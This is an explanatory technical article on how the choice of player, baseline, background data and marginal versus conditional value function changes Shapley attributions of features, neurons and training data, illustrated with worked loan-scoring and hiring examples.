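# How baseline choices change Shapley attributions of model behavior and training data

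## What does a Shapley attribution compute, and where do the choices enter?

A Shapley attribution divides a number among the things that jointly produced it. In machine learning, the number might be a model's prediction for one loan applicant, and the shares might go to the applicant's income, age and debts, to the model's neurons, or to its training examples. In each case, the shares come from the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

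The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which starts from what each group of participants can achieve together and studies how to divide the result. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes the Shapley value as a normative answer to that problem, in which participants who contribute more to the groups they join should receive more. To apply it, an analyst needs to know what every possible group would achieve. A trained model does not supply this information, so the analyst has to construct it, and several reasonable ways of doing so can lead to different shares.

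### The game and the formula

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$. A coalition is a set of players who take part while the others stay out. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a company, where $v(S)$ is the profit on a day when the employees in $S$ come to work.

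When player $i$ joins coalition $S$, the value changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. This change is the player's marginal contribution to $S$. It usually depends on who is already present, so a rule for sharing credit has to combine many marginal contributions into one number. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, does this by imagining that the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all $n!$ orders equally likely. A player's value is the average change on arrival:

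$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in order $\pi$.

Many orders put the same coalition $S$ ahead of $i$. There are $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them, because the members of $S$ can arrive in any sequence and so can the players who come after $i$. Collecting these orders turns the average into a weighted sum over coalitions:

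$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ has a total weight of $1/n$, split evenly among the coalitions of that size.

Two players are enough to see the calculation in full. Let $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(A)=4$, $v(B)=2$ and $v(AB)=10$.

| Order of arrival | A's marginal contribution | B's marginal contribution |
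|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 − 0 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| B, then A | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A receives 6 and B receives 4. The weighted sum gives the same result, since both weights equal one half when $n=2$. A produces 4 alone and B produces 2 alone. The remaining 4 units appear only when both are present, and the averaging splits them equally.

### The four axioms

Why average over orders, and not combine the marginal contributions in some other way? Shapley's justification was to list properties that a fair division ought to have and to prove that only one rule has them all. Textbooks now usually list four:

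- Efficiency. The shares add up to the whole amount: $\sum_i \phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Game theorists normally set $v(\varnothing)=0$. For a model the empty coalition usually has some other value, such as the average prediction, and the players share only the difference.
- Symmetry. Interchangeable players receive equal shares: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
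- Linearity. Shares in a combined game are the same combination of the shares in its parts: $\phi_i(av+bw)=a\,\phi_i(v)+b\,\phi_i(w)$ for any numbers $a$ and $b$. Shapley needed only the additive case, $a=b=1$.
- Null player. A player who never changes anything receives nothing: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.

(Shapley's own list had three entries. As Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, sets it out, the original efficiency axiom also did the work of the null-player axiom.)

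To see why these properties leave only one rule, take a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it includes every member of some group $T$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null and receive nothing. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each receives $1/|T|$. Every game with $v(\varnothing)=0$ is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity fixes the shares. The example above is 4 times the game for $\{A\}$, plus 2 times the game for $\{B\}$, plus 4 times the game for $\{A,B\}$, so player A receives $4+4/2=6$.

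Shapley's 1953 uniqueness proof covered superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. Models often violate that condition, because an extra feature can lower a prediction and a mislabeled training example can lower accuracy. Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) extended the proof to all games. Both results cover how to divide a given $v$ but not how to choose it.

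### Turning a model into a game

Chen and colleagues point out that machine learning models are not cooperative games by default. A model that takes two features as input has no defined output when given only one, so the analyst has to supply a substitute for the missing feature.

The model $f(x_1,x_2)=4x_1+2x_2+4x_1x_2$ predicts 10 for the input $(1,1)$. If the features are the players and an absent feature takes the value 0, then $f(0,0)=0$, $f(1,0)=4$, $f(0,1)=2$ and $f(1,1)=10$. This is the two-player game above, so $x_1$ receives 6 and $x_2$ receives 4. The input $(0,0)$ is the baseline here, a single reference input that supplies the values of absent features.

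Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized this use of the formula as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that the Shapley value is the only method of that form with three desirable properties once the treatment of absent features is fixed. Their value function was the model's expected output given the features in $S$, which they approximated in practice by treating the features as independent.

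The players can also be parts of the model. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the formula to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter detects one pattern across the image. They removed, or ablated, a filter by holding its output at its average over a set of validation images, without changing any weights. The value $v(S)$ was the network's accuracy with only the filters in $S$ working normally. A filter's score therefore measures its contribution to the network's accuracy over many images, whereas a SHAP score concerns one prediction.

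Ghorbani and Zou (2019) had already proposed Data Shapley for training data in *What is your data worth?* Each training example is a player, and $v(S)$ is the test performance of a model trained on $S$ alone. One motive was to work out how much people should be paid for their data, such as each of a thousand patients whose records are used to train a diagnostic model.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that these three kinds of attribution share their techniques and differ mainly in perspective. They are right about the formula, but the resulting numbers are not comparable, because a feature's value of 6 is in units of model output and a training example's value of 0.001 may be in units of accuracy. The computation differs too. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation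 via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that feature attribution can require repeated inference on different feature subsets, while data attribution can require retraining the model on a subset of the data.

### The four choices

Computing a Shapley attribution requires four choices: what counts as a player, what it means for a player to be absent, what quantity $v$ measures, and which weights (or, equivalently, which axioms) determine the average. Together, these choices form the attribution's specification. Small games show that each choice can change the result.

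The first choice is what counts as a player. In an example from Shapley's 1967 text, a left and a right glove together sell for a dollar, and single gloves are worthless. With one left-glove owner and two right-glove owners, the left-glove owner receives about 67 cents and each of the others about 17. If the two right-glove owners act as one player, the game has two symmetric players and the left-glove owner's share falls to 50 cents, even though the gloves are the same. Analysts face the same decision when they choose between pixels and image regions, or between single records and whole institutions. For instance, Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centers with each center as one player, and one center received a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer.

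The definition of absence affects the values of the intermediate coalitions, those with some but not all of the players. In the earlier game, where A's share was 6 and B's was 4, a different substitute for the absent A might raise the value of B alone from 2 to 6 and leave the other three values unchanged. A's marginal contributions would then be 4 and 4, and B's would be 6 and 6. The shares would become 4 for A and 6 for B, reversing the ranking, even though the model's actual output is still 10 and the value of the empty coalition is still 0. Ordinary use of the model reveals only the value of the full coalition, so an analyst cannot check the intermediate values against the model's behavior on complete inputs.

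The attribution also depends on which quantity is being divided among the players. Suppose the model approves an applicant whenever its output is at least 3, and the analyst wants to explain the approval rather than the output. With the original numbers, the coalitions $\{A\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ lead to approval (value 1) and the other two do not (value 0). A now receives all the credit. B, which had 40 percent of the credit for the output, is a null player and receives nothing. Chen and colleagues also list the model's loss on one example and its loss over an entire dataset as quantities that a value function can represent.

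The final choice is the weights. Leave-one-out, which measures how much the full coalition loses when one player drops out, puts all the weight on the last arrival. It gives A $10-2=8$ and B $10-4=6$. These add up to 14, more than the total of 10, because both players get full credit for the 4 units that require them both. Leave-one-out is one of the semivalues, a wider family of attributions that need not satisfy efficiency.

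Other researchers have made similar lists. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by three decisions: how a method removes features, which model behavior it explains, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. Their list omits the choice of players because their players are always features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cover a broader set of methods, including gradient-based ones, and count five specification choices. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a checklist for reporting the assumptions.

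### Estimation error is a separate problem

Even with a complete specification, calculating exact Shapley values is often impractical. A game with $n$ players has $2^n$ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 players and about a billion for 30. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method for arbitrary games is unlikely to exist. Special structure can help; decision trees, for example, allow fast exact calculation for some value functions. In most other cases, software estimates the Shapley value from a sample of coalitions.

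The most direct method follows the random-order formula. It draws $M$ orders at random, records each player's marginal contribution in every one, and averages. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on selecting text for a language model to read, gives a useful bound on the error. There the true value function $v^*$ is not directly available, and a trained approximation $v_\theta$ takes its place. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $\hat\phi_i$ for every player satisfies

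$$\left|\hat\phi_i(v_\theta)-\phi_i(v^*)\right|\le B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}}+2\epsilon$$

where $B$ limits the size of any marginal contribution and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between $v_\theta$ and $v^*$ on any coalition. With 20 players, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term is about 0.12 for 1,000 orders and half that for 4,000. The second term does not depend on $M$ at all. It has a factor of 2 because a marginal contribution is a difference between two values, each of which may be off by $\epsilon$.

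The same reasoning applies when two analysts choose different value functions. By linearity, the gap between their attributions is the Shapley value of the difference between their games, and more sampling will not shrink it. In the pruning paper, $v^*$ is the correct function and $\epsilon$ measures a mistake, but two analysts who define absence differently may both have computed what they intended.

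Research on estimators generally takes the value function as fixed. *Shapley Values* (2025), which analyzes sampling methods, does so explicitly and leaves the choice of $v$ to a different literature. Estimators have improved quickly under this assumption. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved that the Shapley value depends only on differences of the form $v(S)-v(N\setminus S)$, between a coalition and its complement. (In the two-player game, A's share is half of $10-0$ plus half of $4-2$, which is 6 again.) This explains why estimators improve when they sample coalitions in complementary pairs. On NHANES, a health dataset with 79 features, the estimator they built on this result had a mean squared error about 60 times smaller than that of random-order sampling, with roughly 5,900 coalition evaluations for each method.

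Better estimators of this kind get closer to the exact answer for the chosen game, and repeating the calculation with fresh random draws gives a rough estimate of the remaining error. But if one analyst sets the value of B alone at 2 and another sets it at 6, then even with unlimited computing the first will get shares of 6 and 4, and the second will get shares of 4 and 6.

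## How does the reference input or background data change the credit given to features?

The most direct way to fill in absent features is to copy their values from a baseline, such as the input (0, 0) in the earlier two-feature example. For an input $x$ and a baseline $b$, the value function is

$$v_b(S)=f(x_S;\,b_{N\setminus S})$$

where the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all the others take their values from $b$. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call this a single-reference game. The full coalition is worth $f(x)$ and the empty one $f(b)$, so by efficiency the credits add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. They account for the gap between two outputs, and a different baseline leaves a different gap to account for.

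Explanation software usually works with many reference inputs, such as a sample of training examples. This sample is the background data, and the value function averages over its $m$ members:

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_S;\,b^{(j)}_{N\setminus S})$$

(The formula ignores any dependence between absent and present features.) By linearity, the resulting credits are the average of the credits from the $m$ single-baseline games. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) derive the same result in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* for the regression that SHAP software uses to estimate Shapley values. Averaging still requires someone to choose the sample of baselines, and it can hide differences between the credits from individual baselines.

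### A loan score with two baselines

Suppose a lender computes a score as $f=2\cdot\text{income}-3\cdot\text{debt}$ and approves anyone who scores 2 or more. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 scores 1, so the lender rejects the applicant. In a linear model like this one, switching a feature from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output by the same amount in every coalition. The feature's credit is therefore its weight times the difference between the two values, $w_i(x_i-b_i)$.

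If the baseline is an approved applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, income receives $2\times(5-3)=+4$ and debt receives $-3\times(3-1)=-6$. If the baseline is instead another approved applicant, with an income of 7 and a debt of 4, income receives $2\times(5-7)=-4$ and debt receives $-3\times(3-4)=+3$.

| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline score | Credit for income | Credit for debt | Sum |
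|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| (7, 4) | 2 | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Average over both | 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The first two rows are both correct. The rejected applicant earns more than the first person and owes more, so debt explains the lower score. Compared with the second person, the applicant owes less and earns less, so income explains it. The average row gives income no credit because the applicant's income happens to equal the average income of the two reference people. One more unit of income always raises the score by 2, but someone who saw only that row might conclude that the model ignores income.

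When features interact, each feature's credit also depends on the other features' baseline values. Suppose the model penalizes debt less when income is high: $f=2\cdot\text{income}-3\cdot\text{debt}+0.2\cdot\text{income}\cdot\text{debt}$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the applicant's income and debt, the new term adds $0.1(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2)$ to the credit for income and $0.1(x_2-b_2)(x_1+b_1)$ to the credit for debt. Against the baseline (3, 1), income now receives +4.8 and debt −4.4, so income replaces debt as the larger contributor. Raising only the baseline debt, from 1 to 4, increases the credit for income from 4.8 to 5.4.

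Interactions can also make averaging the credits over the background data give different results from using the average input as a single baseline, although the two methods give identical results in a linear model. Using the average of the two reference people, (5, 2.5), as the baseline gives income a credit of 0 and debt a credit of −1. Calculating the credits against each person separately and then averaging them gives −0.3 and −1.3. An analyst who reports only "a mean baseline" could have used either method.

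### Attributions as contrasts

Sarpong and Commey sum up the role of the reference as the question "Compared to what?" A 2019 review by Miller found that people explain events to one another through contrasts. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) draw on this finding in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* and read Shapley values as contrasts too. Merrick and Taly build a procedure around this reading, in which the analyst first decides on the contrast of interest and chooses reference inputs to match, then computes the credits with confidence intervals, and only then interprets them.

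Their main example is a moving company's hiring model that recommends only men who are good lifters. The applicant is a man who lifts well, and the model's output is 1. The model treats its two features symmetrically, yet drawing the background from the applicant population gives being male a credit of 0.05 and lifting a credit of 0.45. The single comparisons behind the average show where these figures come from:

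| Reference applicant | Share of applicants | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, weak lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Man, weak lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Nine in ten applicants are men, so swapping in a random applicant's sex rarely changes anything. This is why common values get little credit, however the model uses them. If all four combinations of sex and lifting ability count equally, both features again receive equal credit, 0.375 each. But this uniform background gives a quarter of the weight to women who lift well, and this population contains none. Merrick and Taly warn that in larger problems uniform sampling can draw so heavily on irrelevant outliers that it hides the patterns that matter. For an auditor who suspects sex discrimination, however,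 a woman who lifts well is the right comparison. When the applicant is compared with her, being male receives all the credit, which no average over the actual applicants would reveal.

Each reference input has its own set of credits, so the spread of those credits gives a standard error for their average, which can be used to compute confidence intervals. These intervals reflect variation from sampling the background, but they don't show whether the background came from the right population.

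### Common baselines and their failures

Analysts choose references for many reasons, including convenience. The usual options correspond to different questions, and each can fail in its own way.

| Reference | Question it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Why does the output differ from that for an all-zero input? | Features equal to zero get no credit, and the all-zero input may be impossible |
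| Mean input | Why does the output differ from that for an average input? | Features at their average get no credit, and no real case may resemble the mean |
| Blurred image | How much does the fine detail matter? | Regions that were smooth to begin with get little credit |
| Training sample | Why does the output differ from the average output? | Opposite comparisons cancel, and common values get little credit |
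| Favorable-outcome group | Why did this case miss the outcome that others got? | The others may differ from this case in almost every respect |
| Nearby points | What separates this case from similar ones? | Features that similar cases share get little credit |

Under the null-player axiom, a feature that already equals its baseline value gets zero credit, because adding it to a coalition changes nothing. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) describes zero baselines as standard practice and points out that they never give a yes-or-no feature credit for the absence of something. For example, an applicant with no debt would get no credit for being debt-free, however much that raised the model's output. Standardizing the data turns zero into the mean, so features at their average value get zero credit instead.

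In image classifiers, a black baseline has the same problem with black pixels. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined image baselines and, according to Izzo and colleagues, argued that machine learning had no well-defined concept of a missing feature. One remedy from the paper is the maximum-distance baseline, the training example furthest from the input. This guarantees a large contrast overall, but the reference changes from one input to the next, and Izzo and colleagues object that the resulting explanations are incoherent.

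Using a training sample as the reference avoids a fixed blind spot, but positive and negative credits can cancel, as in the loan example. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2022) gives an extreme case. The model is $f=1000x_1+x_2$, the input is (0, 1), and both features have a normal distribution centered on 0. The average credits are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, even though $x_1$ would receive −1000 against a reference with $x_1=1$ and +1000 against one with $x_1=-1$.

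### Experiments that vary the reference

Herren and colleagues compared several reference distributions on small, known functions, always explaining the input (1, 1, 1). For $f=-2x_1+1.5x_2+0.5x_3$, independent normal features centered on 0 gave credits of −2, 1.5 and 0.5, as did a single baseline at 0. When the reference points clustered around the input, with a standard deviation of 0.25, all three credits were 0 because the average reference matched the input. Adding the term $-2x_2x_3$ to the function changed the first set of credits to −2, 0.5 and −0.5, reversing the sign of the third feature's credit, while the clustered references still gave three zeros. A fourth distribution, with strongly correlated features, also changed the credits sharply. These constructed examples show how large the effect can be, but not how often it is that large in practice.

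*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) compared two baselines on trained neural operators, which are networks that take a whole field as input, such as the permeability of a porous material at every point, and predict another field. The players were 1,024 grid cells, and absent cells took either the value zero or the mean of the sample. The paper compared the resulting credits on 30 test inputs, explaining the prediction at three locations for each. The median correlation between the two sets of credits was −0.24 for fluid flow through a porous material and −0.02 for a model of diffusion and sorption, so the credits under one baseline were almost no help in predicting those under the other.

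Estimation error is an unlikely explanation, because Stiller and colleagues used 300,000 model evaluations for each reference attribution. They also ran integrated gradients, which assigns credit by adding up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. For the porous material, its results had a median correlation of about 0.96 with the Shapley estimates when both methods used the same baseline, and this held for either baseline. The map therefore changed much more with the baseline than with the method.

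The two baselines disagree because a cell with zero permeability blocks the flow. When absent cells are set to zero, credit therefore concentrates in the cells that control access to the location being explained. When they are set to the mean, fluid can pass through them and the whole field contributes. The disagreement mostly disappears for fields whose average is close to zero, as in the paper's heat-flow problems, because the two baselines are then almost the same.

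A common quality check did not help to choose between the baselines. Stiller and colleagues measured how well the credits predicted the model's output for 10,000 random coalitions. For the porous material, their own estimator scored 0.950 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the mean, a difference they did not consider meaningful. The check compares each attribution with the game defined by its own baseline, so two unrelated attributions can both score well if each is accurate for its own game.

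Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to make short-term forecasts of Lorenz-63, a chaotic system defined by three equations, and applied seven explanation methods to the network. Because they knew the true equations, they could calculate what each type of method should report if the network had learned the physics exactly. The methods fell into three groups: local sensitivities, which need no reference; methods with a built-in reference, typically zero; and methods with a reference that the user chooses, which included exact Shapley values. With one variant excluded, the sizes of the attributions in the last two groups had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the physical calculation for their own group, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the calculation for the other group.

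This study is weaker evidence about Shapley baselines than the neural-operator experiment, because the groups differ in their formulas as well as their references, and the Shapley calculation always used the mean state. It does illustrate how a default can go wrong, since the system never visits the state where all its original coordinates are zero.

Higgs and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues that changed only the baseline. A network predicted the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the credit spread across the tropics and subtropics. With the average climate of 1850–1880 as the baseline, land and midlatitude oceans stood out, a pattern relevant to why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. With the year 2025 as the baseline, the credits were small because they had to add up to only 0.3°C.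 Each baseline corresponds to a different question, and a climate scientist could have a good reason to ask any of them.

### Comparing a rejected applicant with accepted neighbors

Rejected loan applicants often want to know what to change. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that a fixed background suits this purpose badly. Someone with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have held accounts for decades. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, gives each rejected applicant a separate background of similar people whom the model accepts. In the experiments, each background contained the 100 nearest accepted people in the training data.

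Two applicants can have the same credit for a feature even when one needs to raise its value and the other needs to lower it, so the method also reports whether the accepted neighbors have higher or lower values on average than the applicant does.

Albini and colleagues tested this on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset, using up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. They simulated a user who changes only the few features with the highest credits, in the recommended directions, until the model's decision flips. They measured the size of the change as the total distance moved, in percentiles of each feature. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP more often than not led to a smaller change than SHAP with a background of the whole training set, cases with a different label, or cases with a different prediction.

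The result supports matching the background to the purpose, but two aspects of the test favor Counterfactual SHAP. The users were simulated and followed the explanations mechanically. The competing explanations also used the same directions for every applicant, based on correlations in the training data, while Counterfactual SHAP used directions tailored to each applicant. Some of its advantage may come from better directions rather than from the credits.

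Even if the reference must be an accepted applicant, there is still a choice of which one to use. Both reference people in the loan example are accepted applicants, and they lead to opposite explanations. Considering only accepted applicants close to the person whose result is being explained leaves fewer options, but it requires choosing a measure of distance.

### The search for a neutral baseline

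Izzo and colleagues propose a neutral baseline, meant to represent no information. They use a point on the model's decision boundary, where the output favors neither choice. For a classifier that predicts probabilities, this would normally be an input with an output of 0.5.

A boundary contains many points, and using different ones as the baseline can give different credits. In the linear loan model, the inputs (1, 0), (4, 2) and (7, 4) all score 2, the approval threshold. The credits for income and debt are +8 and −9 with the first as the baseline, +2 and −3 with the second, and −4 and +3 with the third, and each pair adds up to −1.

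Izzo and colleagues therefore add a fairness condition. Every feature with a positive weight must sit at the same percentile $p$ of its distribution, and every feature with a negative weight at percentile $1-p$. In a network without hidden layers, under mild continuity conditions, raising $p$ from 0 to 1 moves the output continuously from its minimum to its maximum, so it must cross the boundary. The crossing point is the baseline. For deeper networks, they apply the idea backwards, layer by layer. This produces many baselines, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

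One study compared the neutral baseline, a point where the model has no confidence either way, with zeros, the average, a training sample and the maximum-distance baseline. It used 100 synthetic datasets and records of credit card defaults. Only with the neutral baseline did the model's confidence fall steadily to zero on both kinds of data as features were removed, a result that the baseline's definition nearly guarantees. A more independent test removed the features ranked as most important, retrained the model and measured the loss in performance. The training sample did best on the synthetic data, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. The neutral baseline is a sensible choice for explaining why a case fell on one side of a threshold, but the tests give little reason to prefer it for other questions.

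Ter-Minassian and colleagues use the median as the baseline. They study models that predict survival times, where a few very long times can pull the average far from the typical patient. Their method takes the median output over the background data for each coalition, so the credits account for the difference between one patient's prediction and the median prediction. To test it, they trained a second model to classify patients as above or below the median, then checked whether the median-based or average-based attributions for the first model were closer to the second model's attributions. On 500 heart attack patients, using the median reduced the average gap in the credit for age from 7.84 to 1.87, but the gap for congestive heart failure grew from 0.54 to 1.03. The patient at the median can change from one coalition to the next, so these credits are no longer an average of comparisons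 with individual people.

### Is dependence on the baseline a defect?

A critic could say that an explanation of a model's output should depend only on the model and the input. If changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's credit, the attribution partly reflects the analyst's preferences.

Any attribution that divides an output into shares needs a starting point. Higgs and colleagues note that even methods without a visible baseline have one built in, and that only pure sensitivities, which measure the response to a tiny change, avoid it. Users who never choose a baseline therefore still have one, usually a software default. Herren and colleagues conclude that the baseline distribution is part of the quantity a SHAP score estimates, so there can be no general answer to which Shapley values to use. On this view, variation in scores across baselines is a defect only when the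 baseline is undisclosed or unrelated to the question. Stiller and colleagues advise reporting the baseline with the attribution.

This answers the critic's general point but leaves a practical difficulty. Albini and colleagues note that U.S. credit rules require lenders to name the key factors behind an adverse decision. In the loan example, a lender could truthfully name debt after comparing the applicant with one accepted person, or income after comparing the applicant with another. Disclosing the baseline would show the applicant which comparison the lender made, but not whether it was the right one. When several references suit the question equally well, the lender can report the credits for each. The applicant would then learn that either a smaller debt or a higher income would have raised the score, which the average of 0 and −1.5 does not show.

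## Should absent features be drawn independently of the present ones?

Features often depend on one another. In a loan dataset, for example, people with higher incomes may also have larger debts. The background-data formula keeps the applicant's income but takes the debt from a random person, whatever that person earns. An analyst could instead define a different game by drawing the debt only from people with the same income, or a third game by working out what the debt would become if someone changed the applicant's income.

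### Three value functions

Let $x$ be the input to explain and $X$ a random member of the population. The marginal value function is the background-data formula with the average taken over the whole population:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\right]$$

The conditional value function draws the absent features only from cases that share the values of the present ones:

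$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

The causal value function requires a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Someone sets the present features from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes, and the absent features respond as the graph prescribes. The usual notation for such an intervention is Judea Pearl's $do$:

$$v_{\text{caus}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right]$$

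When features are independent, the conditional and marginal functions are identical. Lundberg and Lee relied on this when they defined SHAP with the conditional function but computed the marginal one. Many papers and the SHAP software call the marginal version "interventional," although it involves no causal graph of the features.

### One model, one input, different credits

Suppose the model is $f=x_1$, so it does not depend on $x_2$. Both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the input is $(1,1)$.

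| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | Causal, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or a third variable causes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v(\{x_1\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{x_2\})$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $v(\{x_1,x_2\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for $x_1$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Credit for $x_2$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The games differ only in the value they assign to $x_2$ on its own. The marginal game draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where its average is 0. Among cases with $x_2=1$, the average of $x_1$ is 0.8, so in the conditional game $x_2$ contributes 0.8 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, an average of 0.4. In the causal game, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the average of $x_1$ to 0.8 if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, but has no effect on $x_1$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or something else causes both.

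For other inputs, the conditional credits are $x_1-0.4x_2$ for $x_1$ and $0.4x_2$ for $x_2$. At the input $(1,-1)$, $x_1$ therefore receives 1.4 and $x_2$ receives −0.4, even though the model's output is still 1.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) work through a similar example with the features swapped. They build several causal structures that produce the same data distribution, so an analyst with unlimited observations of the two features would still not know which causal column to use.

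### Credit for features the model ignores

The main objection to the conditional function is that it can credit a feature the model doesn't use, as it does in giving $x_2$ 0.4. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a model trained on the records of 442 diabetes patients. Training left only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement with nonzero weights, but the conditional values still assigned credit to the other seven features. In a fairness audit, this could lead an auditor to conclude that a lender's model uses a forbidden feature that the lender has removed.

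The null-player axiom allows this because it applies to $v$, not $f$, and adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition changes the value of $v$.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends the marginal value function with a causal argument. It distinguishes a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A clerk can type a different income into a form without changing the applicant's debts. Intervening on one input therefore leaves the joint distribution of the other inputs unchanged, and the expected output after the intervention is the marginal value function, which is why it is also called "interventional". The only causal knowledge the argument needs is that an algorithm's inputs cause its output.

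Janzing and colleagues also tested linear functions numerically, taking a feature's correct attribution to be its weight times its distance from the mean. Marginal scores came closer to this target than conditional scores did. But the target is itself the marginal Shapley value of a linear function, so the test confirms that the two definitions differ without showing which one is right.

### Inputs that never occur

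The marginal function has a different weakness. In the example above, it can combine $x_1=1$ with $x_2=-2$. Among real cases with $x_1=1$, the average of $x_2$ is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so −2 is more than four standard deviations away. Such a combination is an off-manifold input, one that the real data never or almost never contain. It does no harm here because the model ignores $x_2$. A flexible model, however, has had no training on such inputs and could produce almost any output for them, and the marginal average includes those outputs. (A dishonest developer can also exploit this by giving the model special behavior on unrealistic inputs.)

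Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate the problem with handwritten digits. Replacing some pixels in one image with pixels from another produces images unlike any real digit. They argue that this splicing is justified only if the features are independent.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, go further and warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations," even for a linear model. A linear model extrapolates predictably, so strange outputs can't be what makes the explanations wrong. They are wrong in that they differ from the conditional values, which Aas and colleagues treat as the true ones. The test by Janzing and colleagues has the same limitation, but it uses the opposite definition as the standard.

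A small example adapted from Janzing and colleagues isolates the two sides' disagreement. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The example compares the models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$.

| Model | Marginal credits | Conditional credits |
|---|---|---|
| $f=x_1$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $g=x_2$ | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The two models make the same prediction in every case that can occur. Someone who cares only about those predictions has no reason to want different explanations, and the conditional credits are the same for both models. An engineer who needs to know what happens when one input is corrupted should treat the models as different, and only the marginal credits differ between them.

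### Is the question about the model or the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use three studies to argue that whether marginal or conditional values are preferable depends on the application. In their terms, marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data.

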